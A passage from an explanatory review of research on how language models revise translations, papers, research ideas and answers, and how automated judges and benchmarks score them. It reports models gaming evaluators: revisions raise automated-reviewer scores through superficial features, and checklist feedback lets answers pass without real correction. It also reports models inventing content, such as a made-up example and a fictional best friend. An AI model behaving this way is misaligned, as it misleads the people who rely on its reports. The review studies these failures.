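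The rise in s(y) is better evidence because the drafting process did not guarantee it. But Tan and colleagues report these figures only for DeepSeek-V3 revising its own drafts, which were already in its own style. Scoring the drafts the two models exchanged would be more informative. If the projection account is right, Qwen2.5-14B's revisions should make DeepSeek-V3's drafts more probable under Qwen2.5-14B and less probable under DeepSeek-V3. Error correction alone would not be expected to produce that pattern.

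On current evidence, revisers restyle much of the text whether or not it contains errors, and a strong reviser working on a poor draft also corrects many of the errors in meaning.

### Whether fluency is substance in a novel

The professional translators judged blind and their scores played no part in the revising, so the gain in fluency and style meets the definition of an improvement in substance. There is also a good literary reason to count it, since people read novels partly for the prose, and a clumsy translation deprives them of that even if every fact is right. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* notes that mistranslations often do less harm in fiction than in news, and that human translators have poetic licence to alter details for the reader's enjoyment. Chen and colleagues showed native English speakers GPT-3.5's revised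 translations of news alongside human ones, without the source, and the speakers tended to find the revised versions more natural.

More natural phrasing can make a literary translation worse, because some authors write strangely on purpose. If a narrator speaks in broken, repetitive sentences, a reviser that smooths them damages the book but raises s(y). The assessors had the source text and could have noticed this. However, they had labels for awkward and unnatural phrasing, while the closest label for flattening an author's voice was "register mismatch". MQM also only subtracts points, so a translator who finds an equivalent for a hard-to-translate pun scores no higher than one who replaces it with a correct but forgettable sentence.

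Model judges may be worse in this respect. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites evidence that they can penalise creative solutions in literary translation, and adds that studies rarely check for this. The main finding of *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), stated in its title, also suggests that competent prose isn't enough for readers.

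On balance, the gain should count as substantive, but only as a gain in prose quality. It is most valuable where the draft was clumsy and the original was not. It doesn't show that the translation has become more faithful, just as clearer presentation doesn't show that a research paper contributes more. Readers who have only the translation can't easily judge its faithfulness, because they can't tell from a smooth sentence whether the author wrote a rough one or meant something else. If revision does pull texts towards a single style, novels by quite different authors would also begin to sound alike, a drawback that assessors comparing versions of one passage would never see.

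## Research papers and ideas revised or chosen by reviewer scores

Several groups have built systems that revise research papers to raise their scores from an automated reviewer, a language model that writes a conference-style review of a manuscript and gives it a score. The scores go up, but whether the research also improves depends on what the system can do besides rewriting. People have judged the results in only a few of these projects.

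### Three systems that gained points

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, tried to improve 30 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR had rejected 25 of them and narrowly accepted five. An AI agent received each paper with its code and reviews. In each of five rounds, the agent could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text. A separate AI reviewer, with no memory of earlier versions or scores, then reviewed the result, and its comments guided the next round. This reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the revisions. The Stanford Reviewer, an automated service that took no part in the revising, gave the originals 5.50 and the revisions 6.15.

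Both gains are for the best revision of each paper, not the last one. Vats and colleagues published the first reviewer's scores in every round for ten randomly selected papers, and averaging them shows how much this matters:

| Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Best revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The last versions scored half a point more than the originals, while the best versions scored 1.3 points more. Individual scores varied a lot, and one paper started at 7 and then got 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. Keeping the highest of several noisy scores is a form of reranking, and it produces a gain even if the papers haven't improved. If a reviewer's scores for an unchanged paper varied with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of five would on average be about 1.16 points above the paper's true level. That is as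 large as the gain reported for all 30 papers. The scores of these ten papers vary by about a point between rounds, although some of that must reflect real changes. Half a point is a fairer estimate of the improvement, but even that is uncertain with only ten papers.

In a control condition, the agent received no outside review and was given the same instruction in every round to criticise its own paper. It improved much less than it did with outside review. However, only the reviewer that had guided the agent scored this comparison, so the reviewer's comments may have helped the agent do better research or just learn what raises that reviewer's scores.

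Some of the changes look substantive, because running an experiment gives the agent external feedback. One paper described an attack in which a small patch in an image makes a vision model fail. The revised version reported that a patch covering a tenth of the image also harms a model that nobody has tampered with. It attributed 30.4 points of the 76.4% loss in quality to the covered image and 46.0 to the attack. If the experiments are right, this corrects the original claim. The same version also reported perfect detection of the attack from only 15 test queries, a sample its reviewer criticized.

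Vats and colleagues report that the agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only two of 18 weaknesses in the idea. This is partly because the agent was told to keep the paper's central contribution and to leave unresolved any criticism that would require replacing it. The criticisms seem to have been fair. Of the 17 objections to novelty that remained at the end, 14 cited specific earlier work, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections.

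A similar loop for empirical economics, which Zhu and Wang (2026) describe in *HLER*, shows the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed a dataset, wrote a paper, reviewed it and carried out the extra analyses that the review asked for. The average scores over 12 completed runs were:

| Quality | First draft | Final draft | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Identification | 4.1 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
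| Data quality | 5.4 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Policy relevance | 5.1 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Novelty | 5.2 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Overall | 4.8 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

Identification means how convincingly the analysis separates a cause from other explanations. The gain in identification is plausible, because the reviewer asked for additional robustness checks in ten of the 12 first reviews and the system could run them. But the overall score began level with the average of the five separate ratings and ended more than 0.4 points above it, close to the score for clarity. An overall score needn't be an average, but clear writing may have raised it more than the other ratings justified. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that the evaluation is circular, because the same model wrote and reviewed the papers, and say that human reviewers would provide stronger evidence.

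Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consulted people in *APRES*, which tests a system that edits a paper's text but cannot run experiments. A model first searched for the rubric, or set of scoring criteria, that best predicted how many citations a paper would have a year after publication. A second search, of up to 120 steps, then rewrote each paper to score well on that rubric. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, borderline papers gained 3.33 points and clearly rejected ones gained 2.98. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, borderline papers gained less, 2.86 points against 3.34. Zhao and colleagues conclude that revision is most effective on sound papers with flawed presentation. That is plausible, but only o3 improved the borderline papers more. Those papers did end with higher scores, but they had also started higher.

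The rubric scores don't show that the new versions would attract more citations, because a feature that accompanies citations in existing papers may not cause them. The human comparison is better evidence. Three people with machine-learning experience compared each of 364 originals with its revision, without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs, and revisions won 813 of the 1,092 individual votes (74%). So the papers did become better to read, as the translations did. Zhao and colleagues warn that the rewriting may have introduced subtle inaccuracies. A reader comparing two versions of an unfamiliar paper could easily miss them.

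### What agreement between two automated reviewers proves

The Stanford Reviewer's higher scores make it less likely that AppliedScientist's gains came merely from exploiting a quirk of the reviewer that guided it. But two language models can give higher scores for the same superficial features, such as an extra table or a frank-sounding paragraph about limitations, so Vats and colleagues' conclusion that the gains in quality are genuine doesn't follow. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) warn in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* that replacing human reviewers with models may trade variance for bias. Models may agree with each other more than people do because they rely on the same misleading cues.

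On past ICLR submissions, the average human rating correlated at 0.57 with the scores from AppliedScientist's reviewer and at 0.51 with those from the Stanford Reviewer. But these correlations compare different papers, none of which had been revised to raise either model's score. Good papers tend to have many ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes, so a reviewer that counted ablations would rank ordinary submissions fairly well. An agent that added pointless ablations to a weak paper would still raise its score from that reviewer, and from any other reviewer that counted them.

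The Stanford Reviewer's gain of 0.65 points is also little more than half the guiding reviewer's 1.16. That would be expected if part of the gain was specific to the guiding reviewer, although the two may simply use the scale differently. Noise may also have inflated the 0.65. If that figure is an average of the Stanford Reviewer's own highest scores, it has the same upward bias. It is less affected if the guiding reviewer chose the versions. Either way, the reviewers' agreement is a reason to have experts compare the originals and revisions blind, as Zhao and colleagues did, but it can't replace that comparison.

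### Counting defects in AI-written papers

Counting specific faults is one way to avoid relying on a model's general impression. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific slop as recurring breaks in the reasoning that connects the parts of a paper, even though each part looks plausible by itself. Its benchmark, SciSlopBench, contains 390 AI-written papers, of which 143 were produced by FARS, a fully automated research system, and 247 were submitted to Agents4Science 2025, a venue for papers written mainly by AI. The benchmark pairs each with a human-written paper from a leading venue, matched as closely as possible by research problem and type of contribution.

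They count six defects. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which the AI-written paper scored worse, with ties counting as half.

| Defect | What is counted | AI paper worse |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cross-references | Sections, tables, figures and other items that no other section mentions | 90.5% |
| Cluttered method figure | Kinds of material in the main diagram, such as results, that don't show how the method works | 80.9% |
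| Isolated citations | Citing sentences that don't connect the cited work with any other | 79.3% |
| No concrete example | Papers that report results in a table but never show a single input, output or case | 76.4% |
| Repetition | Sentences that largely copy an earlier section word for word | 72.3% |
| Unprepared claims | Key claims in the introduction that come before the context supporting them | 58.6% |

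A combined score identifies the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, a lower rate than missing cross-references give alone. Binoculars, a detector based on word probabilities, identifies it in 68.7%, and the better of two automated reviewers, given the full papers, in 68.5%. The reviewer's result is another reason for caution about automated reviewers, since all the human papers had passed peer review at a leading venue and Agents4Science had rejected 199 of its 247 submissions.

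Oh and colleagues designed the measures themselves, so independent judgements are a useful check, and ICLR's acceptance decisions agree with the measures to some extent. Among 1,177 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, rejected papers tended to have worse slop scores than accepted ones in every year. But this is again a correlation among papers that nobody had revised to improve the counts, so it cannot show that adding a cross-reference makes a paper better.

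### Three ways of revising the same papers

Oh and colleagues then had Claude Haiku 4.5 revise all 390 AI-written papers for up to three rounds. In general revision, the model had to improve each paper without any information about the six defects. The most successful of the three versions of general revision used the coding agent Claude Code, and another supplied comments from an automated reviewer. In slop-aware revision, the model received definitions of the defects, their locations and advice on fixing them.

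The third procedure, SciSlopHarness, also supplied definitions and locations, but a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked every edit. It compared each changed paragraph with the original manuscript and, where available, the experiment's results and code, and kept a change only if these sources supported it. The editor could also leave a listed defect alone if fixing it would add something the argument didn't need.

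The next table shows the difference in defects between the average revised paper and the average matched human paper. Positive numbers mean the revised papers had more defects.

| Defect | Original | Claude Code | Slop-aware | SciSlopHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | +0.399 | +0.191 | −0.400 | +0.100 |
| Missing cross-references | +0.201 | +0.180 | −0.660 | +0.078 |
| Unprepared claims | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.200 | +0.048 |
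| Isolated citations | +0.289 | +0.188 | −0.411 | +0.085 |
| Cluttered method figure | +0.265 | +0.265 | +0.265 | +0.089 |
| No concrete example | +0.427 | +0.372 | +0.372 | +0.119 |
| Total distance | 1.780 | 1.395 | 2.307 | 0.519 |

General revision left most of the defects. Even Claude Code reduced the total distance from the human papers by only about a fifth, and the version with an automated reviewer reduced it slightly less. Slop-aware revision cut three of the counts far below the human average. SciSlopHarness came closest to the human papers on every measure, and its total distance was 63% smaller than Claude Code's.

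#### One conclusion, revised twice

Slop-aware revision has the worst total, but only because the total counts having fewer defects than human papers as an error. Less repetition than usual is not obviously a fault. The revision's effects on the text are better evidence against it.

One of the papers presents a way of generating text faster. Its conclusion reports a speedup of 21% to 22% and adds that the method works well whichever threshold the user sets. A table elsewhere gives results for different thresholds, but no other section mentions it, so it counts as a missing cross-reference. Slop-aware revision added references to three sections, three tables and two figures throughout the conclusion. The count of missing cross-references fell almost to zero, but most of the new references only point to a section, table or figure without connecting its contents to a claim.

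SciSlopHarness added a single reference, to the threshold table, right after the claim about thresholds. It also stated that every threshold of 32 or more in the table beat the ordinary method. Readers can now check the claim and see that it doesn't cover thresholds below 32.

Slop-aware revision did more harm to other papers. In one, it deleted four citations along with a repeated sentence, so the paper no longer credited that earlier work. SciSlopHarness rewrote the sentence and kept all four. In a paper with no concrete example, slop-aware revision made one up about a rubber ball falling five metres, although its instructions forbade inventing examples. GPT-4 similarly invented a best friend when its judge asked for personal anecdotes. SciSlopHarness's editor also tried to add an unsupported example to the paper that had none, but the second model removed it, leaving a statement that the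 paper had no individual cases to show.

#### Removing one part at a time

Oh and colleagues tested what each part of SciSlopHarness contributes. After every round, a program checked that all citations and reported numbers remained, references still pointed to something that existed, and the length had not changed too much. The full procedure passed every check and ended 0.17 from the human average. This figure is not directly comparable with the totals above. With definitions and locations but no review of the edits, the distance was only 0.11, but 23% of rounds failed a check. With review alone, the distance was 0.30 and 17% of rounds failed. With definitions and review but no locations, the distance was 0.25.

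Anyone choosing between the two versions by slop score would have picked the one without a reviewer, even though it sometimes damaged a paper's content and its papers were less trustworthy.

#### How far to trust the 63%

Some of SciSlopHarness's lead comes from the way Oh and colleagues set up the comparison. Only SciSlopHarness could edit images, so the other methods could not fix cluttered figures. On unprepared claims, every other method has the same average score as the originals to three decimal places, even though these methods rewrote the text. In one published example, slop-aware revision halved that score, so the averages may not come from rescoring the revised papers. The scoring also gives half credit to a paper that admits it has no concrete example, even though the admission doesn't give readers one.

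Without these three measures, SciSlopHarness's distance from the human papers is still 53% smaller than Claude Code's, so its lead is not only a result of those choices. The lead might come partly from the second model, however, which was stronger than the editor and than the reviewer used in general revision. The scale of the repetition figures is also puzzling. If they are plain shares of sentences, at least 40% of the sentences in an average human paper would have to be largely copied from earlier sections, which is hard to believe.

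SciSlopHarness used the defect counts to decide where to edit, so they are local scores for this procedure. Human readers could provide an independent test, but Oh and colleagues report no human ratings of the revised papers, and their evidence from human reviewers covers only ICLR submissions that they had not revised. The comparison with experiment records is independent of the counts and gives good reason to think that the edits were better supported. But only the FARS papers came with the code behind their results, so for most of the other 247 papers, the second model presumably had little besides the original manuscript to check against.

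Records also can't show that an experiment was worth doing. A reader can use them to check that a table supports a sentence, but not that the method is new or that anyone needs it. Somebody usually has to try an idea to learn whether it is worthwhile.

### Ideas that lost their lead when people tried them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. The researchers weren't told whether a person or a model had written their idea. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on the results. A separate group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas had come from.

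#### How the model's ideas were chosen

All the ideas came from Si and colleagues' earlier study, which used reranking on a large scale. For each of seven topics in language-model research, Claude retrieved relevant papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. Claude then judged proposals in pairs over five rounds, with each win worth one point, and the system kept those with the most points.

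Given one accepted and one rejected ICLR submission, both rewritten as proposals, this ranker picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. It did much worse on the new ideas. It distinguished those that experts rated in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter only 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The experts agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time, so their ratings were a weak standard for judging the ranker.

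The earlier study also included 49 AI ideas that its first author had picked by hand, only 17 of which Claude had also picked. Experts gave the hand-picked ideas an average overall score of 5.32, compared with 4.83 for Claude's picks and 4.69 for the human-written ideas. The execution study combines its AI ideas into one group, so it doesn't compare the two ways of picking. That group averaged 5.38 before execution, closer to the hand-picked ideas' average, but a sample of 24 could differ from either set by chance.

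#### What happened to the scores

| Quality | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, experts rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged lower on all four. Their overall score fell by 1.98 points, against 0.63 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference. The human ideas' final lead is less certain, because it isn't significant on any measure when each idea counts once.

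Unequal execution doesn't seem to explain the result. Reviewers found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average rating. Some AI proposals did call for more than a researcher could deliver. One included a plan for native speakers to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer had singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a model as judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but the gap remained significant when those ideas were excluded.

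A more general reason is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, and they often assumed that it would. Once they had results, they could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, or that the experiments left out an obvious comparison.

#### What this means for reranking

The study is relevant to reranking because a ranker of ideas is meant to predict proposal scores. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09. If that is typical, even a ranker that perfectly predicted experts' opinions of proposals would not find better projects. The problem would then be what the score measures, which is separate from how accurately a judge can pick the best of several answers.

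The evidence for this is weak, though. With 24 ideas, a correlation of −0.09 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to 0.3. An earlier selection had also removed most of the pool. If it removed the worst ideas, the remaining ones would be more alike, and proposal scores would predict less among them than in the whole pool.

The study also cannot show whether ranking helped, because that would require carrying out randomly chosen AI ideas from the same pool and comparing them with the top-ranked ones. Selection might explain part of the drop in the AI ideas' scores after execution. The AI ideas were picked from a large pool, whereas each human expert supplied just one. If the ranker and the reviewers favored the same exciting but impractical proposals, selection would raise the scores before execution and make the later drop larger. This could happen whether Claude or the first author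 picked the ideas.

*Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Micah Zhang, 2026) compared refining proposals before choosing among them with reranking unrefined ones, using a small open-weight model to both write and judge the proposals. The judge rated none of the raw or reranked ideas as strong, and reranking lowered the average score from 3.9 to 2.7. Refinement produced more than 20 strong, distinct ideas per run, and judges from other model families generally agreed that it helped. But the rubric gave higher scores to proposals that named a dataset, a baseline and a metric, which a model can add whether or not the method works. Nobody carried out the refined ideas to test whether they worked any better than Claude's.

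## RefineBench: finding the faults versus fixing them

When Oh and colleagues had a model revise AI-written papers, it left most of the defects in place until they gave it the defects' definitions and locations. A model that revises badly may therefore be able to fix faults but not find them. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two abilities by giving models different amounts of information about what was wrong with their answers. Some chatbot users likewise say what to change, while others just ask for a better version. Lee and colleagues used a small model to classify 159,134 queries that people had sent to ChatGPT, and it labelled about 10% as requests for a revision.

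### How RefineBench scores an answer

The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 domains. Nearly half are in mathematics and statistics, 19% in humanities and social science, and 14% in law. The problems come from Stanford University, essay exams at South Korean universities, the California Bar Exam and Humanity's Last Exam. Each has a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, 9.9 on average. For example, one essay question asks for causes and solutions based on several passages, including one on hate crimes against Asian Americans and one on how people form groups. One of its criteria is whether the answer identifies the main phenomenon in the first passage.

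A model has five turns, one for a first draft and four for revisions. After each turn, GPT-4.1 marks every criterion yes or no. The main score is the percentage of answers that meet every criterion, so an answer that meets nine out of ten counts as a failure. Lee and colleagues also report the average share of criteria met, which sometimes moves in the opposite direction.

Some of the exam bodies supplied their own marking criteria, but most problems came with only a reference answer. For these, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted checklists, which Lee and colleagues then revised by hand. As a check, GPT-4.1 marked the reference answers, and the researchers dropped the 1.1% of criteria that those answers failed. Six experts with doctorates then reviewed 854 criteria from 100 problems and judged 96.1% appropriate.

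A criterion can be appropriate and still be a weak test of whether the answer is right. One of the published chemistry problems asks for the structure of an unknown substance. Its eight criteria cover steps in the reasoning, but none requires the correct structure. A computer science problem asks for a program's running time in milliseconds, but a model that gave only the right time would score zero. One of the criteria for that problem is whether the answer suggests a small integer type for a variable.

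GPT-4.1 helped write the checklists, filtered them and graded the answers, and it was also one of the 34 models tested. Its grading prompt contains the question, the answer being graded and the checklist, but not the reference answer, so it often has to judge whether a step is correct without one. On these same problems, only 23.4% of its own first drafts met every criterion.

To test the grader, the experts judged 100 answers on one criterion each, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 90% of the time. But a strict score depends on about ten verdicts per answer. If GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected one satisfied criterion in ten at random, a perfect answer to a ten-criterion problem would pass only about 35% of the time. If it mostly errs by accepting unmet criteria, an answer that confidently announces each required step could pass without getting the steps right. The 90% figure doesn't show which error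 is more common.

### Revision with and without help

In the unaided condition, the prompt told the model to stop if there was absolutely nothing left to refine and otherwise to keep improving its answer. In guided revision, the model received the criteria it had failed, reworded as instructions such as "The response should accurately...". Two models also took part in an intermediate condition, in which they saw the whole checklist but not which criteria they had failed. The strict scores after five turns were:

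| Model | First draft | Unaided | Shown all criteria | Told which criteria it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | not tested | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | not tested | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | not tested | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | not tested | 30.1 |

When revising without guidance, 14 of the 34 models improved and 20 got worse, with changes between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 18 more perfect answers out of 1,000, but the average share of criteria it met fell slightly, from 72.5% to 71.4%. Other models lost much more by that measure, including Llama 4 Maverick, which fell from 47.3% to 37.5%. An earlier version of *RefineBench*, with 1,002 problems, reported that revision without guidance consistently made answers worse. The later results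 are less negative because nine of the 11 commercial reasoning models improved a little.

Even with guidance, GPT-5 scored oddly low, reaching 79.0 while the much weaker Qwen2.5 72B reached 88.1. Its first drafts met a smaller share of the criteria than Claude Opus 4.1's (53.4% against 64.5%), yet more of them were perfect. This could happen if some of GPT-5's answers were excellent and others were missing or incomplete. Lee and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens and acknowledge that a higher limit might change the results. Some of GPT-5's small unaided gain may therefore come from finishing answers that it had run out of tokens to write.

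Lee and colleagues conclude that some models can refine their answers but don't identify what to fix. They also tested this by giving models feedback on only half of each checklist. The models used that feedback but still struggled with the criteria in the other half.

### What the feedback gives away

The feedback and the final mark come from the same checklist, which weakens this conclusion. A model that learns which criteria it failed also learns what the grader will look for. In guided revision of the running-time problem, the model would learn that its answer should suggest a small integer type. Adding that suggestion would raise the score without correcting any mistake.

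Sometimes the feedback contains the answer. An ecology problem lists eight groups of species and traits and asks which three groups fit together. One criterion is whether the response selects the right ones, "i.e., 1, 4, and 8". A model that failed this criterion would only have to copy the numbers. In a probability problem about a marble that jumps between bins, a criterion includes the main insight in the solution, that the chance of escape is linear or constant away from two special bins.

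The intermediate condition helps to measure this effect, because a model that sees the whole checklist must still work out which criteria it has failed. After one revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.7 with the whole checklist and 76.4 when told which criteria it had failed. Llama 3.1 70B scored 45.0 and 43.2 in the same two conditions. So most of the early gain came from knowing the criteria, and both models were reasonably good at checking their answers against them.

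Guided revision gained its lead in later rounds, when the model received new verdicts from the grader after each attempt. Once an answer met every criterion, there was no feedback left to give, so the problem presumably counted as finished. No model's guided score fell between turns, which is consistent with this. If so, a model needed to satisfy an imperfect grader only once in five attempts.

The half-checklist condition is the closest to a held-out test, because the unrevealed criteria could not guide the revision. Fixing the named faults did little for the rest of the answer, so the guided gains are mostly local by this test. But the criteria in a checklist cover largely separate points, so there is no strong reason to expect fixing one to help with another.

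Guided revision still leaves some of the work to the model. One statistics problem asks whether six statements are true or false, with proofs or counterexamples, and its first criterion is whether the answer gets all six right. Feedback that an answer failed this criterion reveals at least one mistake but not which statement is wrong, so the model still has to do the mathematics. The smallest models also gained far less from guidance than the large ones. If the feedback usually contained the full answer, Llama 3.1 8B should have ended well above 30.1.

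*RefineBench* therefore gives good evidence that large models can meet a detailed standard once someone tells them what it is. It is weaker evidence that they can't find their own mistakes, because an unaided model may have found nothing wrong with a correct answer that omitted something on the checklist. Giving models the checklist before they write their first drafts would show whether revision contributes anything beyond knowing the criteria. Counting correct final answers before and after guided revision would show how many of the gains are real corrections.

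Results from the unaided prompt may also understate what self-critique can do, because the model wasn't asked to list faults before rewriting. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that a separate critique step improved revision in most of its reasoning tests, especially for weaker models. Individual corrections were still unreliable, but a majority vote over several revised answers helped cancel out the bad ones.

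### Law and the collapse of DeepSeek-R1's answers

Law was the main exception to the poor unaided results. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points there and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, equivalent to about 11 and seven more perfect answers out of 142. Both improved little in mathematics and statistics, while GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. With so many combinations of model and subject to compare, a few gains of this size could be due to chance. The experts reviewed 854 criteria, none of them from law, so there is also less evidence that the law checklists are sound.

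If the gains are real, they may come from adding material rather than correcting errors. In one bar exam problem, a seller tries to back out of selling a lakeside plot and plans to cut down its old oak trees. The reference answer considers a temporary restraining order, a preliminary injunction, a correction to the contract and an order to complete the sale. A second draft can add a remedy the first one missed without finding any error in the first. Law checklists are also the longest, with 13.4 criteria on average, so broad coverage raises the score. Models have probably been trained on many sample bar answers, so they may include what examiners reward without being told to.

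DeepSeek-R1 shows how much a strict score can hide. Between its second and third turns, its strict score barely moved, from 8.5 to 8.6, but the share of criteria it met fell from 44.3% to 33.7%. Lee and colleagues tracked the changes at each turn:

| Turns | Still met | Met, then failed | Failed, then met | Still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 to 3 | 25.0% | 19.1% | 8.1% | 47.8% |
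| 3 to 4 | 31.9% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 64.3% |

From the second turn to the third, DeepSeek-R1 stopped meeting about 43% of the criteria it had met and began meeting about 14% of those it had failed. The next round changed very little. RefineBench describes these percentages as changes in whole answers, but they match the share of criteria met. Only about 8% of the whole answers were perfect.

The losses may not all be new mistakes. After the first turn, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 70% fewer reasoning tokens and did much less checking. In one third-turn example, it reviewed its solution to a problem about throwing balls into boxes and found it "complete and correct", with nothing to change. If it then replied with a brief comment instead of repeating the whole solution, the grader would have marked many criteria as failed even though the solution contained no new mistakes.

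### Locating a mistake without revealing the answer

The distinction between finding and fixing mistakes goes back to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple reasoning tasks and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, PaLM 2 was putting four words in alphabetical order and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People annotated four of the tasks; they needed no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of one, only 52.9% of the time.

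Tyen and colleagues then tested correction separately. They told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was, and it kept the steps before that point, tried up to eight times to write a different version of the faulty step, and continued from there. A control used a randomly chosen location instead. The results show how often this fixed wrong answers and broke right ones:

| Task | Fixed, true location | Fixed, random location | Broken, true location | Broken, random location |
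|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

This is a cleaner test than guided revision on *RefineBench*, because knowing where the error is doesn't reveal the correct step. It does rule out the original step, which makes guessing easier, but the random control shows that the true location helped well beyond the effect of trying again. The paper's title still overstates how well models correct errors, since PaLM 2 failed to fix between 56% and 82% of its wrong answers even with the exact location. PaLM 2 was an early model and its correction method was very simple, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models fix errors.

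Learning only that an answer is wrong seems to help much less. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that Self-Refine gained only about 5% in mathematics even when an outside source identified the wrong answers. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small model to locate mistakes. It beat prompting PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks but was still not accurate enough for correction. In simulations, a locator generally had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before the gains from correction outweighed the losses. Researchers have since taken the trained-model approach much further with proof verifiers.

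Among later benchmarks, CriticBench, by Lin and colleagues (2024), tests how well models criticise and correct reasoning in five domains. RealCritic, by Tang and colleagues (2025), rates a critique by whether it leads to a better result. Unlike *RefineBench*, neither varies how much of a checklist the model sees.

### Tool-use errors in 2026

The published *RefineBench* results stop at models from 2025, and no scores for 2026 models seem to be public. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives more recent evidence on whether models can fix faults that something else has found. It tested nine models on 200 tasks that require tools, such as a search function, with an average of seven types of constraint per task. A task might limit the number of tool calls, require one tool before another or set the format of the final answer. Code checked every step and reported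 any violation in detail.

This design avoids two problems with *RefineBench*. The grader is human-checked code, and the model knows the constraints from the start, so feedback doesn't reveal a hidden standard. Claude Opus 4.6 still corrected only 65.4% of its violations, every other model corrected fewer than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.6%.

These rates can't be compared directly with Claude Opus 4.1's 98.4 on *RefineBench*, which counts perfect answers rather than corrected faults. They also understate the models' ability to fix errors, because some violations are irreversible. For example, an agent that exceeds the limit on interaction rounds has no turns left to recover. But the models also failed to correct some reversible violations, including faults in the final response. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 reasoned at length before acting, they sometimes changed correct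 parameters while trying to fix a wrong one, so the error persisted.

Feedback still made a large difference to some models. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of tasks without any violation, and 34.2% when Ye and colleagues also counted tasks in which it had corrected its violations. GPT-5.2 committed fewer violations, completing 18.2% of tasks without one, but it recovered from them less often, so its total rose to only 24.5%. An agent's developer would need both figures, because a model that recovers well is of little use where the first wrong action can't be undone.

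## Mathematics answers compared at equal computing cost

When a mathematics problem has one correct answer, researchers can measure the effect of revision without a judge. The result can still mislead if the revision procedure uses the correct answer, or if revision gets more computation than the method it is compared with. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identifies both faults in early studies of self-correction.

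### Gains that depended on knowing the answer

Some of those studies had reported large gains on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Their programs compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once the model had it right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with this help and without it:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised twice without this help |
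|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

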